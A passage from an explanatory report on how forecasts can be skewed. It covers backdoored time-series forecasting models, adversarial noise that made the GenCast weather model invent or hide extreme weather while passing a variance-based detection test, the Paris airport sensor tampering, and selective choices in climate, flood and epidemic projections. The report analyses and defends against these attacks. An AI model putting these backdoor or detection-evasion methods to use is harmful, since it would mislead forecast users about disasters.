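Chen and colleagues train the forecasting model together with the trigger, which an outsider could not do to someone else's model, although they describe their attacker as having only black-box access. The attacker also has to know how the network turns forecasts into decisions. The results therefore fit a dishonest supplier or employee better than a stranger.

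### How realistic are these attacks?

All of these results are laboratory demonstrations, and in practice an attacker would have serious difficulty controlling both the training and the later inputs. In BackTime's first traffic dataset, poisoning 30% of the series means altering data from about 107 of 358 road sensors. To trigger the full backdoor, the attacker would have to control the same sensors for 20 minutes. In BadTime, the attacker needed to alter only two series, but had already run the training.

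Work on a related attack suggests that reaching the sensors is the harder part. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) tested five traffic models against tampering with live inputs, without a backdoor. In three out of four settings, the most damaging method used the public layout of the road network to choose which sensors to attack, and it required no access to the model. Keeping a model secret therefore offers little protection, but guarding the sensors and the data feed protects against attacks with or without a backdoor.

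A company that sells an institution both its historical archive and its live data feed would already have access to the model's training data and its live inputs. It would not need to break into the institution's systems or touch the model, though no study has tested this arrangement.

An attacker who controls the live inputs might not need a backdoor, since false readings can also mislead a model without one. In the most complex task in the power-grid study, GridTroj raised costs by 27.8%, compared with 14.0% for an attack on the inputs alone. But Chen and colleagues ran the input attack on an older type of forecasting model, which may explain part of the difference. The main advantage of a backdoor is probably that a small change to the inputs can produce a forecast the attacker chose in advance.

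Real institutions may also have checks that these experiments left out. Most of the studies tested whether general-purpose anomaly detectors would notice the tampering. Chen and colleagues added simple physical checks and found that BackTime and BadTime could produce impossible data, such as solar power at night. Their own attack, GridTroj, produced almost none, but only because they had built physical limits into it.

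Another limitation is that the tests mostly used standard benchmark datasets of traffic counts, electrical measurements and weather-station readings. Lin and colleagues describe their weather data as readings from about 1,600 places in the United States, but the source they cite is for a German weather station's record. The data closest to finance were daily exchange rates for eight currencies. None of the tests involved a river-flow model, an epidemic model, a catastrophe model or a national weather service's system.

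There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a deployed forecasting model. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four prominent cases of data poisoning as real-world examples, none of which involves a backdoored forecasting model. One concerns a Microsoft chatbot, another the manipulation of Wikipedia and a large image collection, and a third a pro-Russian network whose articles may end up in the training data of language models. The fourth is closest to forecasting, because it involves a model that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin, but it was a research study and harmed no patients.

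The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a working backdoor is hard to notice. But people who want to profit from a false number often have easier options, such as tampering with rain gauges, as the Colorado farmers did.

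## Can weather forecasts be manipulated unnoticed?

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that forecasts can be manipulated unnoticed. They made a leading AI weather model predict extreme weather that never occurred and miss real disasters by adding errors to its input data that were far smaller than those already there. Nobody has documented such an attack on a working weather service. The experiments used adversarial inputs, which don't require a backdoor.

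### From measurements to a weather forecast

For a global forecast, data assimilation estimates the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at each point of a grid covering the planet. Stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites rarely take measurements at those points, so the estimate also relies on a short-range forecast. Meteorologists call that forecast's expected error the background error. A change to the estimate that is much smaller than the background error is hard to notice, because the estimate could easily have been off by that much anyway.

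Assimilation also dilutes a single false reading. Suppose a short-range forecast and four nearby stations are equally reliable, and the forecast and three of the stations give a temperature of 18°C. If someone heats the fourth station's sensor to 22°C, a simple average of the five figures is 18.8°C, which includes only a fifth of the false warming. Real systems use more elaborate weights and also screen out readings that look like errors.

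Satellites supply about 90% of the data used in weather forecasts, and many countries operate them, so every weather service depends on instruments it doesn't control. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) counts 49 American, 14 European and three Chinese satellites among the contributors.

A physics model uses equations to calculate the coming weather from this starting grid. An AI model trained on decades of past weather can produce a global forecast in under ten minutes on one computer. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic judge the newest AI models to be at least as good as the best physics models on most of the variables that matter (*Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, 2026). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national services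 across Europe, has developed an AI model, AIFS, as well as its physics model. According to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald, a Google DeepMind model beat almost every physics model and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season.

AI has not replaced the rest of the system. Most AI weather models still start from the assimilated grid, though Eos' *The AI Revolution in Weather Forecasting Is Here* divides the work into five steps, from observation to public forecast, and describes possible uses of AI in each. ECMWF researchers are exploring a model that forecasts directly from the observations. It would skip assimilation, and with it the routine comparison of each reading with a short-range forecast. Unless another check replaced that comparison, a false reading would probably reach the forecast more easily.

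### The GenCast experiments

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, Google's AI weather model, which forecasts from the two most recent estimates of the atmosphere. GenCast begins each step of a forecast with random noise and gradually refines it, so repeated runs give slightly different forecasts, which form an ensemble. This randomness makes the model harder to steer, because a change to the input has to work for any starting noise. The attacker had white-box access to GenCast and could add noise to the assimilated grid. The added noise had to average zero for each variable, and its spread had to stay within a set limit.

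The researchers chose 100 populated places and used weather data from 2022. At each place, they tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain by adding noise to the grid two days ahead. They then ran a statistical test to see whether a defender could have noticed the noise.

| False extreme | Added noise, as a share of the usual background error | Cases the test caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | About 0.08% | About 3% |
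| Temperature | About 0.08% | About 3% |
| Rain | Under 0.05% | 0.2% |

If the background error for temperature were 1°C, noise of 0.08% would come to less than a thousandth of a degree.

Small changes to the input values can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a forecast depends equally on a million values, and each changes by one unit. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the forecast typically moves by about 1,000 units. If every change pushes the forecast in the same direction, it moves by a million. A real weather model is far more complicated, but this is why carefully chosen noise can shift a forecast by an amount that ordinary measurement error of the same size almost never does.

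The study's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. The comparison with one satellite is an estimate. The experiments limited the size of the noise on the grid and did not alter individual satellite readings, so they don't show how much raw data an attacker would have to control to produce that noise.

Imgrund and colleagues also used this method to hide or move three past disasters in GenCast's forecasts. For Hurricane Katrina, which devastated New Orleans in 2005, they shifted the predicted path so that the storm appeared to miss the city. They hand-picked the three cases, so we can't infer how often this would work. These results may still be the most troubling in the study, because a missed disaster usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

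The low detection rates are good evidence that simple checks on the amount of noise would fail, especially since the defender in the test had theoretically ideal conditions that no weather service would have. They are weaker evidence that every kind of check would fail, because the test looked only at variance (how widely the values were spread), and the attack had limited the variance of its noise from the start. A test that looked for unusual patterns across the map might do better.

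### What an attacker would still need

White-box access is the easiest requirement to meet. It is an unrealistic assumption in many fields, but the developers of leading weather models generally publish them in full, and Mahendran and colleagues agree that the assumption is realistic for weather forecasting.

Getting the noise into the grid would be much harder. The researchers wrote it directly into the assimilated values, while a real attacker would have to alter raw satellite data or break into the weather service. Altered satellite data would go through error checks and then be combined with measurements from many other sources. The attacker would have to predict the effect of this processing to leave exactly the right noise on the grid, and the researchers did not attempt this. Someone inside the weather service who could edit the grid directly would avoid the problem, but might also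 have simpler ways to change the published forecast.

The attacker also has to prepare the noise before GenCast's inputs, the two latest states of the atmosphere, are known. Imgrund and colleagues suggest forecasting those two states from the two before them. Any error in that forecast could make the noise less effective.

Weather services also keep updating their forecasts. If an attacker removes a hurricane from Monday's forecast for Wednesday, it may reappear a few hours later when new measurements arrive, unless the attacker tampers with those too. When a warning requires several consecutive forecasts to agree, as a formal alert from the European Flood Awareness System did, updating protects better against invented disasters than hidden ones. If three forecasts must agree, an attacker has to corrupt all three to fake an alert but may need to corrupt only one to delay a real alert.

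Attackers have broken into weather services before. Arif and colleagues cite a September 2014 cyberattack on the US weather agency NOAA, which compromised four of its websites and temporarily disrupted satellite images. There is no sign that the attack altered a forecast.

### A second attack, with larger changes

In December 2025, Arif and colleagues published a related attack, called WAAPO, on FourCastNet, an older AI model, again with white-box access. They tried to alter the starting state so that FourCastNet's forecast for the next day resembled the weather it would normally predict for five days ahead. When they changed all 20 of the model's variables without restriction, the altered temperature forecast was closer to that target than to the true weather. They got similar results when they changed only surface temperature.

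The attack was less precise when Arif and colleagues also confined the changes to South America. The forecast changed only there, but the new temperatures did not match the target. They suspect that the model weakens a local change by mixing in information from neighbouring areas. Their experiments dealt mainly with temperature, and they leave hurricanes to later work.

The paper describes the changes as imperceptible, partly because they were smaller overall than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. The worldwide temperature change was 57% of the size of that noise, and the South American change was 11%. This comparison is misleading because the noise was spread over all 20 variables and the whole globe, while the attack was concentrated in one variable. Averaged over only the values it changed, the attack was about two and a half times as strong as the noise in the worldwide test and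 about twice as strong in South America.

Changing only the temperature might also expose the attack, because temperature, pressure and wind are related and a forecaster who compared them might notice the mismatch. WAAPO therefore shows that an attacker can steer a second AI weather model, but it is poor evidence that the steering would go unnoticed. The evidence that an attack could go unnoticed comes almost entirely from GenCast.

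### Checking an AI forecast against a physics model

A physics model is a useful check on an AI forecast because it is hard to fool both with the same noise. Training an AI model requires a quick way to calculate how each number affects the result, and an attacker can use the same calculation to find the most damaging changes. Mahendran and colleagues say that physics models are vulnerable in principle, but that finding such changes would take too much money and time for an attack to be feasible. That may be too strong, since meteorologists already calculate which small errors grow fastest in a physics model when they build ensembles. Still, there is no particular reason to expect noise designed for GenCast to push a physics model towards the same false forecast.

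Checking a forecast against a physics model can work even if both models start from the same altered grid. If the noise is tiny, the grid is still almost correct, and the physics model's two-day forecast should barely change. Large false readings could mislead both models, so the check might miss them.

Running a physics model takes a supercomputer, so a service that relied on AI might run one only when the AI model predicted something extreme. This would expose a false hurricane forecast, because the physics model would show ordinary weather, but it would miss a real hurricane left out of the AI forecast, because nobody would order the check. Imgrund and colleagues raise this problem. To catch hidden disasters, a service has to compare the two models all the time.

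Checking AI forecasts against physics forecasts costs little extra for a large centre that already runs both kinds of model. It is harder for countries that could never afford a supercomputer, because they would need to get physics forecasts from someone else. Cheap AI forecasts are most attractive to these same countries.

Disagreement between the models is also common without any tampering. If the AI model is usually better, as Google DeepMind's was with hurricanes in 2025, forecasters will have good reason to trust it when the two disagree. Comparing several AI models may also help. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that an attacker might be unable to find a change that fools every model in a group and still passes for natural noise. They add that a wide spread between the forecasts could signal low confidence.

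### How weather services and Google have responded

Imgrund and colleagues told the GenCast team about their findings, but Google does not appear to have replied publicly. A white paper by Mahendran and colleagues, dated February 2026, comes closest to a response from a weather service. The technology company Eviden wrote it under a contract for Destination Earth, a European Union programme that ECMWF helps to run. Two ECMWF employees were among the reviewers, but the paper does not give ECMWF's official view.

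The white paper treats the GenCast attack as a serious concern. It reports that nobody has observed such attacks on operational systems and that they would require considerable expertise and effort, but adds that a state might conceivably manipulate its own weather satellites. The difficulty of such an attack is better evidence that none has happened than the lack of known cases is.

Mahendran and colleagues consider data poisoning less practical than altering live inputs. Weather models mostly learn from well-documented historical records, so a change to those records would be easy to detect, and it would affect only models trained afterwards. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker for systems that keep retraining on new data.

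A common defence in other fields is to include tampered examples in a model's training so that it learns to ignore small changes. This is difficult for weather models because a small difference in the atmosphere today can determine whether a storm forms next week, and a model that ignored such differences would forecast less accurately. Mahendran and colleagues recommend this kind of training only where a model reacts sharply to a change that should not matter.

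Imgrund and colleagues want to delay the large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted, while Mahendran and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, testing with simulated attacks and open communication about security. The case for delay is strongest where an AI model would replace the physics model. Where forecasters keep both and compare them every day, delay would mean giving up better forecasts to prevent an attack that nobody has yet shown to work outside a laboratory.

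### When an honest model misses a record

AI models can miss extreme weather without any tampering. They learn from past weather, and a record-breaking event falls outside that range. A physics model may also get a record wrong, but its equations still apply at 45°C even if that temperature has never occurred before. If an AI model's training data for a region never exceeds 42°C, it has no examples of how much hotter the region can get, and may predict something close to the old record.

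In a 2025 test described by the Miami Herald, Pedram Hassanzadeh's team at the University of Chicago trained FourCastNet on four decades of weather data with all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above removed, then gave it the conditions that came before much stronger storms. The retrained model forecast storms that were too weak. A model can be excellent at forecasting hurricanes like those in its training data and still fail on one stronger than any of those, so the success of AI in the 2025 hurricane season doesn't contradict this result.

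This weakness can look just like sabotage, as with the Canadian river model whose forecasts were too low on high-flow days. Comparing the model with a physics model can't distinguish the two, since the physics model may predict the extreme correctly in both cases.

It helps to run the same AI model again from a starting grid built without the suspect data.

| Cause of the low forecast | Physics model | Same AI model, independent starting grid |
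|---|---|---|
| Honest weakness on records | Probably predicts the extreme | Still too low |
| Altered input data | Probably predicts the extreme | Probably predicts the extreme, unless it is a record |
| Covertly biased model | Probably predicts the extreme | Still too low |

If the new forecast shows the extreme, the original input deserves a closer look. A single run isn't proof, because two untampered starting grids can lead to different forecasts, so the investigator would need an ensemble from each. If the new forecast is still too low, the input probably didn't cause the error, but the comparison can't distinguish an unintentional weakness in the model from a deliberate bias. If several AI models from different developers all underestimate the same record, a shared lack of training examples is a more likely explanation than sabotage.

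The weakness could also help an attacker avoid detection. If someone made a model miss a record-breaking storm, many experts would probably blame the model's training. Nobody has documented such an attack, and the attacker would have to know in advance that a record-breaking storm was coming.

### The Paris sensor

The suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle airport in April 2026 was cruder. Somebody appears to have heated the temperature sensor that Polymarket used to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. There is no evidence that this changed any weather forecast.

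The size and speed of the temperature jumps made them suspicious. On 15 April, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the temperature reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall as usual, but then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reported that no neighbouring station recorded a matching change on either day. Euronews (2026) noted that other sources gave different figures for 6 April. A weather change would normally affect more than one station, so these comparisons pointed to a problem at the airport.

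The Straits Times reported that humidity plunged at about the same time as the temperature rose on 15 April. Warm air can hold more moisture, so heating air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding water lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. A heater held near the instruments would therefore produce both changes. A gust of warm, dry air could have a similar effect, so the drop in humidity doesn't prove that someone used a heater, but such a gust would be hard to reconcile with the normal readings nearby.

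People outside Météo-France, the French national weather service, helped expose the jumps. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, reported both jumps to the service, according to Kennedy and colleagues. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali also reported at least some of the data. He was already watching the airport's readings closely because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when a measurement passes a set level. Traders on Polymarket also questioned the results. They had bet about $1.4 million on the two days, and the total for each day was more than double the usual amount for Paris in April.

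Météo-France then examined the data and inspected the station. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" as a reason for the complaint to the airport police. The statement makes an ordinary software fault less likely, but it does not include a method. The hairdryer story began as online speculation, and Euronews described it as unverified. The police opened an investigation, but neither they nor prosecutors appear to have announced an arrest, a charge or a finding.

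The checks that worked in Paris would be much less useful against the GenCast attack. They exposed a jump of 4 or 5 degrees at one station while the surrounding stations stayed normal. In the GenCast experiments, the noise covered the whole grid and every change was far smaller than the usual error, so no location would stand out from its neighbours. The GenCast attack would be harder to carry out, however, because the attacker would have to control data for much of the planet, whereas the person at the airport may have needed only a heat source and access to the sensor.

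The false readings could have done harm beyond the betting market. Pilots and air traffic controllers use data from the same station for take-offs and landings, and Hallali warned that errors in the data can be dangerous. Polymarket's Paris bets still depend on a single station, though Ta Nea reported that the company switched them to the sensor at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, without announcing the change or reversing the payments.

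## How can climate and disaster-risk projections be skewed?

Someone can skew a climate or disaster-risk projection by picking assumptions that favour a particular answer and hiding how they picked them. A projection estimates what would happen under stated conditions, such as a given path of greenhouse gas emissions. A weather service learns within days whether its forecast was right, but a projection for 2080 may take decades to test. Even then, an error in the projected temperature doesn't prove the model was wrong, because emissions may not have followed the assumed path.

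### A flood risk that one house cannot reveal

Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year. Its chance of staying dry through a 30-year mortgage is 0.99^30, or 74%, so the chance of at least one flood is 26%. If someone halves the stated yearly chance to 0.5%, the calculated 30-year chance falls to 14%, and a buyer might decide to go without flood insurance.

| Yearly chance | At least one flood in 30 years | No flood in 50 years | Two or more floods in 50 years |
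|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 61% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 78% | 3% |

Fifty years of records at the house could not show which figure was right. At either 1% or 0.5%, the most likely record is no flood at all, and a single flood would be only about 1.6 times as likely at the higher figure. Telling the two apart reliably would take roughly 2,000 years of records, and the river and the climate would change long before then.

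An auditor can learn more by pooling data from many houses. If 1,000 houses flood independently, there should be about 100 floods over ten years at an annual risk of 1%, and about 50 at 0.5%. That difference is much too large to be due to chance. But neighbouring houses flood together, so 1,000 houses in one valley may be little more informative than one. A bias confined to that valley would be very hard to detect by pooling.

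### Choices that can be bent

Insurers and governments use simulations called catastrophe models to estimate losses from storms, floods, fires or earthquakes. Catastrophe models and climate models both require many judgements that reasonable experts could often make differently.

The choice of emissions scenario has caused a long public dispute. RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions published in 2011, assumed no climate policy and a huge expansion of coal. In 2013 the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science, projected that it would lead to about 4.3°C of warming by late this century. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that RCP8.5 was meant as an unlikely, high-risk case, but some research papers called it "business as usual", which made an extreme case look like the expected one. Over the past decade, global emissions have been closer to a medium scenario.

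In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues judged that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor were implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and emissions had grown more slowly. Their new high scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and give no probabilities, and an article for the US think tank AEI objects that nobody formally assesses plausibility. In *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026), Gavin Schmidt describes the change as normal updating. The revision also removed the lowest emissions paths, so it did more than correct an exaggeration.

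The choice of baseline period can matter just as much. If a river had two great floods in 50 years, both in the last 15, the estimated yearly chance of one is 4% using the whole record and 13% using only the last 15 years. The longer record gives a less noisy estimate, but the shorter one may better reflect the present climate. Someone who tries both and reports only the convenient result hides how much the estimate depends on the period chosen.

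Climate modellers routinely tune their models, which means adjusting uncertain settings, such as those for clouds too small for the model to simulate. Very different settings can fit the same past temperatures. Suppose one model has greenhouse gases causing 1.5°C of past warming and air pollution masking 0.3°C of it, while another has 2.0°C and 0.8°C. Both match an observed rise of 1.2°C, but the second will predict more warming as greenhouse gases build up and the air gets cleaner. A modeller could secretly choose between them based on how much future warming they predicted, and the fit to past temperatures would not expose the choice.

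A damage function converts a physical event into a loss, for example by assuming that a metre of water destroys 20% of a house's value. If the true share is 30%, the estimate is a third too low even when the flood forecast is perfect. The discount rate then converts future losses into today's money. At 2% a year, €1 billion of damage in 75 years is worth €226 million today, but at 5% it is worth only €26 million. Economists disagree about the right rate for honest reasons, and a government that chooses 5% instead of 2% can reduce the apparent benefit of a sea wall that prevents this damage by almost 90% without changing the flood forecast.

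Small choices also add up. If a consultant makes five choices that each lower the estimated loss by 15%, the final estimate is 56% lower, though each choice might be defensible on its own.

Someone can skew a projection without changing the model by reporting only some of its results. In 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published three scenarios from one climate model. According to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, the scenarios projected warming of 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15°C per decade from 1984, and the observed rate has been 0.23°C. Showing only the highest scenario could make the model look far too hot, and showing only the lowest could make it look far too cool.

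Like the flood agency's 5% margin, these choices become covert bias only if someone hides them from users. A consultant who runs three scenarios and deletes the two that would lower a client's land value is covertly biasing the projection, even if the remaining scenario is defensible.

### North Carolina's sea-level law

In 2010, scientific advisers recommended that North Carolina prepare for the sea to rise 39 inches (about a metre) by 2100. Coastal Review's *Sea level rise debate brings curtain down* (2012) reported that this was more than triple the historic rate. Developers and some coastal counties questioned the science and feared that rules based on it would stifle growth. Good Morning America reported that residents also worried about the cost of home insurance.

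Some legislators tried to restrict how sea-level rise could be projected. A draft bill quoted by Planetizen allowed only historical data from after 1900 and provided for extending the past rate in a straight line, which would have cut the projected rise from 39 inches to less than 13. The final law, the North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act To study and modify certain coastal management policies* (2012), omitted that restriction. It barred the state's Coastal Resources Commission from defining a rate of sea-level change for regulation before July 2016, but left local governments free to set their own. It also ordered an updated scientific report on the evidence for rising, steady and falling seas.

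Supporters could reasonably argue that the state should review an uncertain estimate before imposing costs on landowners. Critics accused the state of deliberately ignoring climate change. The legislature acted in public, so this was not covert bias. But for four years, state coastal rules could not include a rate of sea-level rise, which in practice is close to assuming a rate of zero.

Later measurements are evidence against the straight-line method, at least for the oceans as a whole. *Sea levels are rising as predicted* reports that NASA researchers found the global rate of rise had doubled over three decades. It also describes how two researchers at Tulane University tested the IPCC's 1996 projection that seas would rise about 8 centimetres over 30 years. The actual rise was 9 centimetres, but the models had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres,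 so their accuracy was partly luck.

### The US Energy Department's climate report

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy (2025) published a critical review of climate science and invited public comments. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked its five authors. According to the department's *Climate* page, they concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive efforts to limit it could do more harm than good. The day the review came out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases.

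Critics accused the report's authors of selective reporting. In *The Fix Is Still In* (2026), the climate scientist Andrew Dessler argues that they quoted studies misleadingly, left out contrary results and made simple errors. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, consulted dozens of scientists and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in the report. Benjamin Santer, whose research helped identify the human influence on climate, said it misrepresented his work (SciTechDaily, *Leading Climate Scientist Rebuts "Factually Incorrect" US Government Climate Claims*, 2026). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

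Ross McKitrick, one of the five authors, replies in *How A Highly Politicized "Follow The Science" Crowd Is Using Litigation* that they had complete editorial independence, relied on mainstream research and wanted to explain evidence that public discussion had downplayed. He also considers their process more open than the IPCC's, because they planned to publish the comments they received and their replies, while IPCC reviewers must keep drafts confidential.

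Two advocacy groups sued over how the department had set up the working group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026), a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the department had acted unlawfully because the working group was subject to the law on federal advisory committees. In an email released in the case, another author, Steven Koonin, urged his colleagues to keep their discussions off government addresses, where the public could request them. RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain* (2026) presents this as an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Koonin wrote in the same email that he didn't think they had said anything untoward, but feared that others would twist their words.

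The ruling addressed the committee's legal status but did not settle the scientific dispute. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the judge found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the advisory committee law. The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in early 2026, but Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision* reported that the final rule did not rely on the report. In October, a court refused to suspend the repeal while a legal challenge continued. Dessler wrote in November that one of the authors had told him about a revised report.

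The group deliberated in private, but anyone could compare its published claims with the studies it cited. That made the alleged selective reporting much easier to investigate than a hidden model setting would have been. The critics' findings are strong evidence of errors and omissions, but weaker evidence that the group intended to mislead.

### Risk scores for individual homes

In September 2024, Zillow, the largest US property listings site, began showing risk scores for flood, wildfire, wind, heat and air quality. The scores came from First Street, a company that models climate risk. In November 2025, Zillow removed them from more than a million listings after the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies property listings, objected. *Zillow drops climate risk scores after agents complained of lost sales* (De Chant, 2025) also reports complaints from estate agents.

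CRMLS argued that the flood predictions were inaccurate, telling Real Estate News (2025) that some homes had a very high predicted chance of flooding despite decades without a flood. Some owners who disputed their scores found no way to challenge them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings*. First Street says buyers need clear information about climate risk. Zillow still links to First Street's website and called the company "the standard for climate risk financial modeling", according to Garza's *Zillow Quietly Removes Climate Risk Scores From Listings* (2025).

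A flood-risk score can be right even if a few of the houses it rates as high-risk have stayed dry. Suppose a score gives a house a 90% chance of flooding within 30 years, or about 7.4% a year. If the score is right and the risk has been constant, one in ten such houses would still have stayed dry for the past 30 years. CRMLS also said, in a statement quoted by Inman's *Zillow reverses course and removes climate data from listings* (2025), that almost five years of experience had proved many predictions very wrong. But even if the score is right, about two-thirds of these houses would stay dry for five years. A fair test would count the floods at all houses with similar scores.

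CRMLS had a stronger case when it doubted the precision of the scores. FlowingData's *Zillow removed climate risk scores because property level modeling is not foolproof* (2025) quotes an expert saying that a model needs details such as a building's foundation, its first-floor height and whether it has a basement. An owner can check those details immediately, whereas it might take centuries of flood records to show that a score was wrong. A right to see and correct the details would help with both honest errors and covert bias. Both sides also have money at stake, since agents want sales and First Street sells risk data.

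### Have climate models exaggerated warming?

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with observations, four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little. If climate modellers had been exaggerating for decades, most of their old projections should have been too hot.

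Hausfather and colleagues then separated errors in the models from wrong guesses about emissions. They divided each temperature rise by the change in forcing, which is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences, in watts per square metre. They multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to measure the climate's sensitivity. Suppose a model predicted 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.8, but the real figures were 0.6°C and 1.2. Both give a sensitivity of 1.85°C, so the error came from the assumed emissions and not from the model's response to them. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. Of the other three, two were too sensitive and one was not sensitive enough.

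The team tested projections made before the outcomes were known because a model can be tuned to fit the past. However, a projection passed if its difference from observations could plausibly have been zero, so a small bias could escape notice. Gavin Schmidt, a member of the team, works at the NASA institute that produced the three 1988 projections, but the team still counted all three as misses on the simpler temperature test.

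The latest generation of models gives more reason for suspicion. In December 2025, Hausfather updated the comparison in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. Models from around 2004 closely matched the warming since 1970, those from around 2011 warmed about 10% too fast, and the average of those from around 2020 warmed 23% to 25% too fast. Unusually sensitive models caused most of the latest excess, and the IPCC openly adjusted for it in its own projections. Over the past 15 years, though, the world has warmed by about 0.4°C per decade, faster than the model average. Hausfather suspects that natural variability explains part of this and thinks it is too early to say whether the sensitive models were right.

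*Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* offers stronger evidence of a shared error. Roy Spencer, who also co-wrote the Energy Department report, found that all 39 models he examined showed the lower atmosphere over the tropics warming faster than measurements did. A common mistake in the physics could explain this agreement, which doesn't show that anyone intended the error. Others complain that projections are too low. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, describes research that found the sensitive models more accurate and put warming under existing policies at 3.25°C instead of 2.6°C.

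The record therefore gives little evidence that modellers have systematically exaggerated global surface warming, but it can't rule out bias in estimates of local floods or financial losses, which depend on many more assumptions.

### Backdoors in climate and catastrophe models

None of these disputes involved a backdoor, and there appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of one in a climate or catastrophe model. In a model built from physical equations, hidden behaviour would have to be written into the code or settings, where another programmer might find it. An insurer that licenses a catastrophe model may be unable to inspect the code, so official review of such models could matter more. Hypothetically, a supplier could lower the estimated losses for one district, and decades might pass before insurance claims revealed the change.

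## How can epidemic forecasts be skewed?

The easiest way to skew an epidemic forecast is to change the counts of cases, hospital admissions or deaths that go into it. Officials have published misleading counts, and forecasts that nobody tampered with have stayed badly wrong for months, but there appears to be no documented case of anyone secretly altering an epidemic forecasting model. Most epidemic forecasts look only a few weeks ahead, so users can check them much sooner than a climate projection. But the later counts they check against usually come from the same agency that supplied the original ones. If that agency keeps missing the same kinds of deaths, a forecast that also misses them will look accurate.

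### From case reports to a forecast

When an infection spreads freely, new cases grow exponentially. At a growth rate of r per day, C daily cases become C × e^(rt) after t days. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects, so an epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The growth rate also depends on the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. If that time were always five days, R would equal e^(5r).

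Suppose a city has 1,000 new cases a day and the true growth rate is 10%, but someone lowers the estimate to 8%.

| Growth rate per day | Doubling time | R | Daily cases after 7 days | Daily cases after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 days | 1.65 | 2,014 | 20,086 |
| 8% | 8.7 days | 1.49 | 1,751 | 11,023 |

Over 30 days, cases grow about 20-fold at the true rate and about 11-fold at the false one, so this small bias cuts the 30-day forecast by 45%. It cuts the one-week forecast by only 13%, which could easily pass for ordinary error. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or more careful, but hospitals have to arrange for beds and staff before they know when that will happen.

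Forecasters can't observe infections directly. An infected person may take days to fall ill and longer to get tested and appear in a report, and many people never take a test. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects forecasts from outside teams, and its *Behind the Model* describes the two main kinds of model they use. Statistical models extend the pattern in past counts, while transmission models simulate how a disease passes between people. Both kinds depend on reported counts, so false counts can make either one estimate the wrong growth rate.

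### Delays, definitions and testing

A constant undercount doesn't change the growth rate. If cases grow by 10% a day and an agency always finds half of them, reported cases also grow by 10% a day, but the forecast will be half as high as it should be. A changing undercount does more damage because it also distorts the growth rate. If the share of cases that the agency finds falls from 50% to 38% over two weeks, reported cases grow by only 8% a day. A government could cause this without falsifying any reports, by restricting who can get tested. It could also happen unintentionally when laboratories run out of capacity.

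Delaying every report equally can lower a forecast without changing its growth rate. At 10% growth, a count that is three days old is 26% lower than today's, so someone who holds every report back for three days and presents the old figures as current lowers the whole forecast by 26%. If only the latest reports are late, a rising epidemic seems to level off until they arrive. *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems* (Hu, Han and Liu, 2026) lists delays and revisions among the common reasons why epidemic models become less reliable.

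A change in the case definition can look like a change in the epidemic. If cases double every week and an agency stops counting a group that makes up 30% of them, the next weekly count rises by about 40% instead of 100%. A forecaster who compares the two weeks would estimate daily growth at 5% instead of 10%. After another week the estimated growth rate is correct again, but the counts stay 30% too low. A note beside the figures explaining the change would prevent the mistake.

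### Nursing-home deaths in New York

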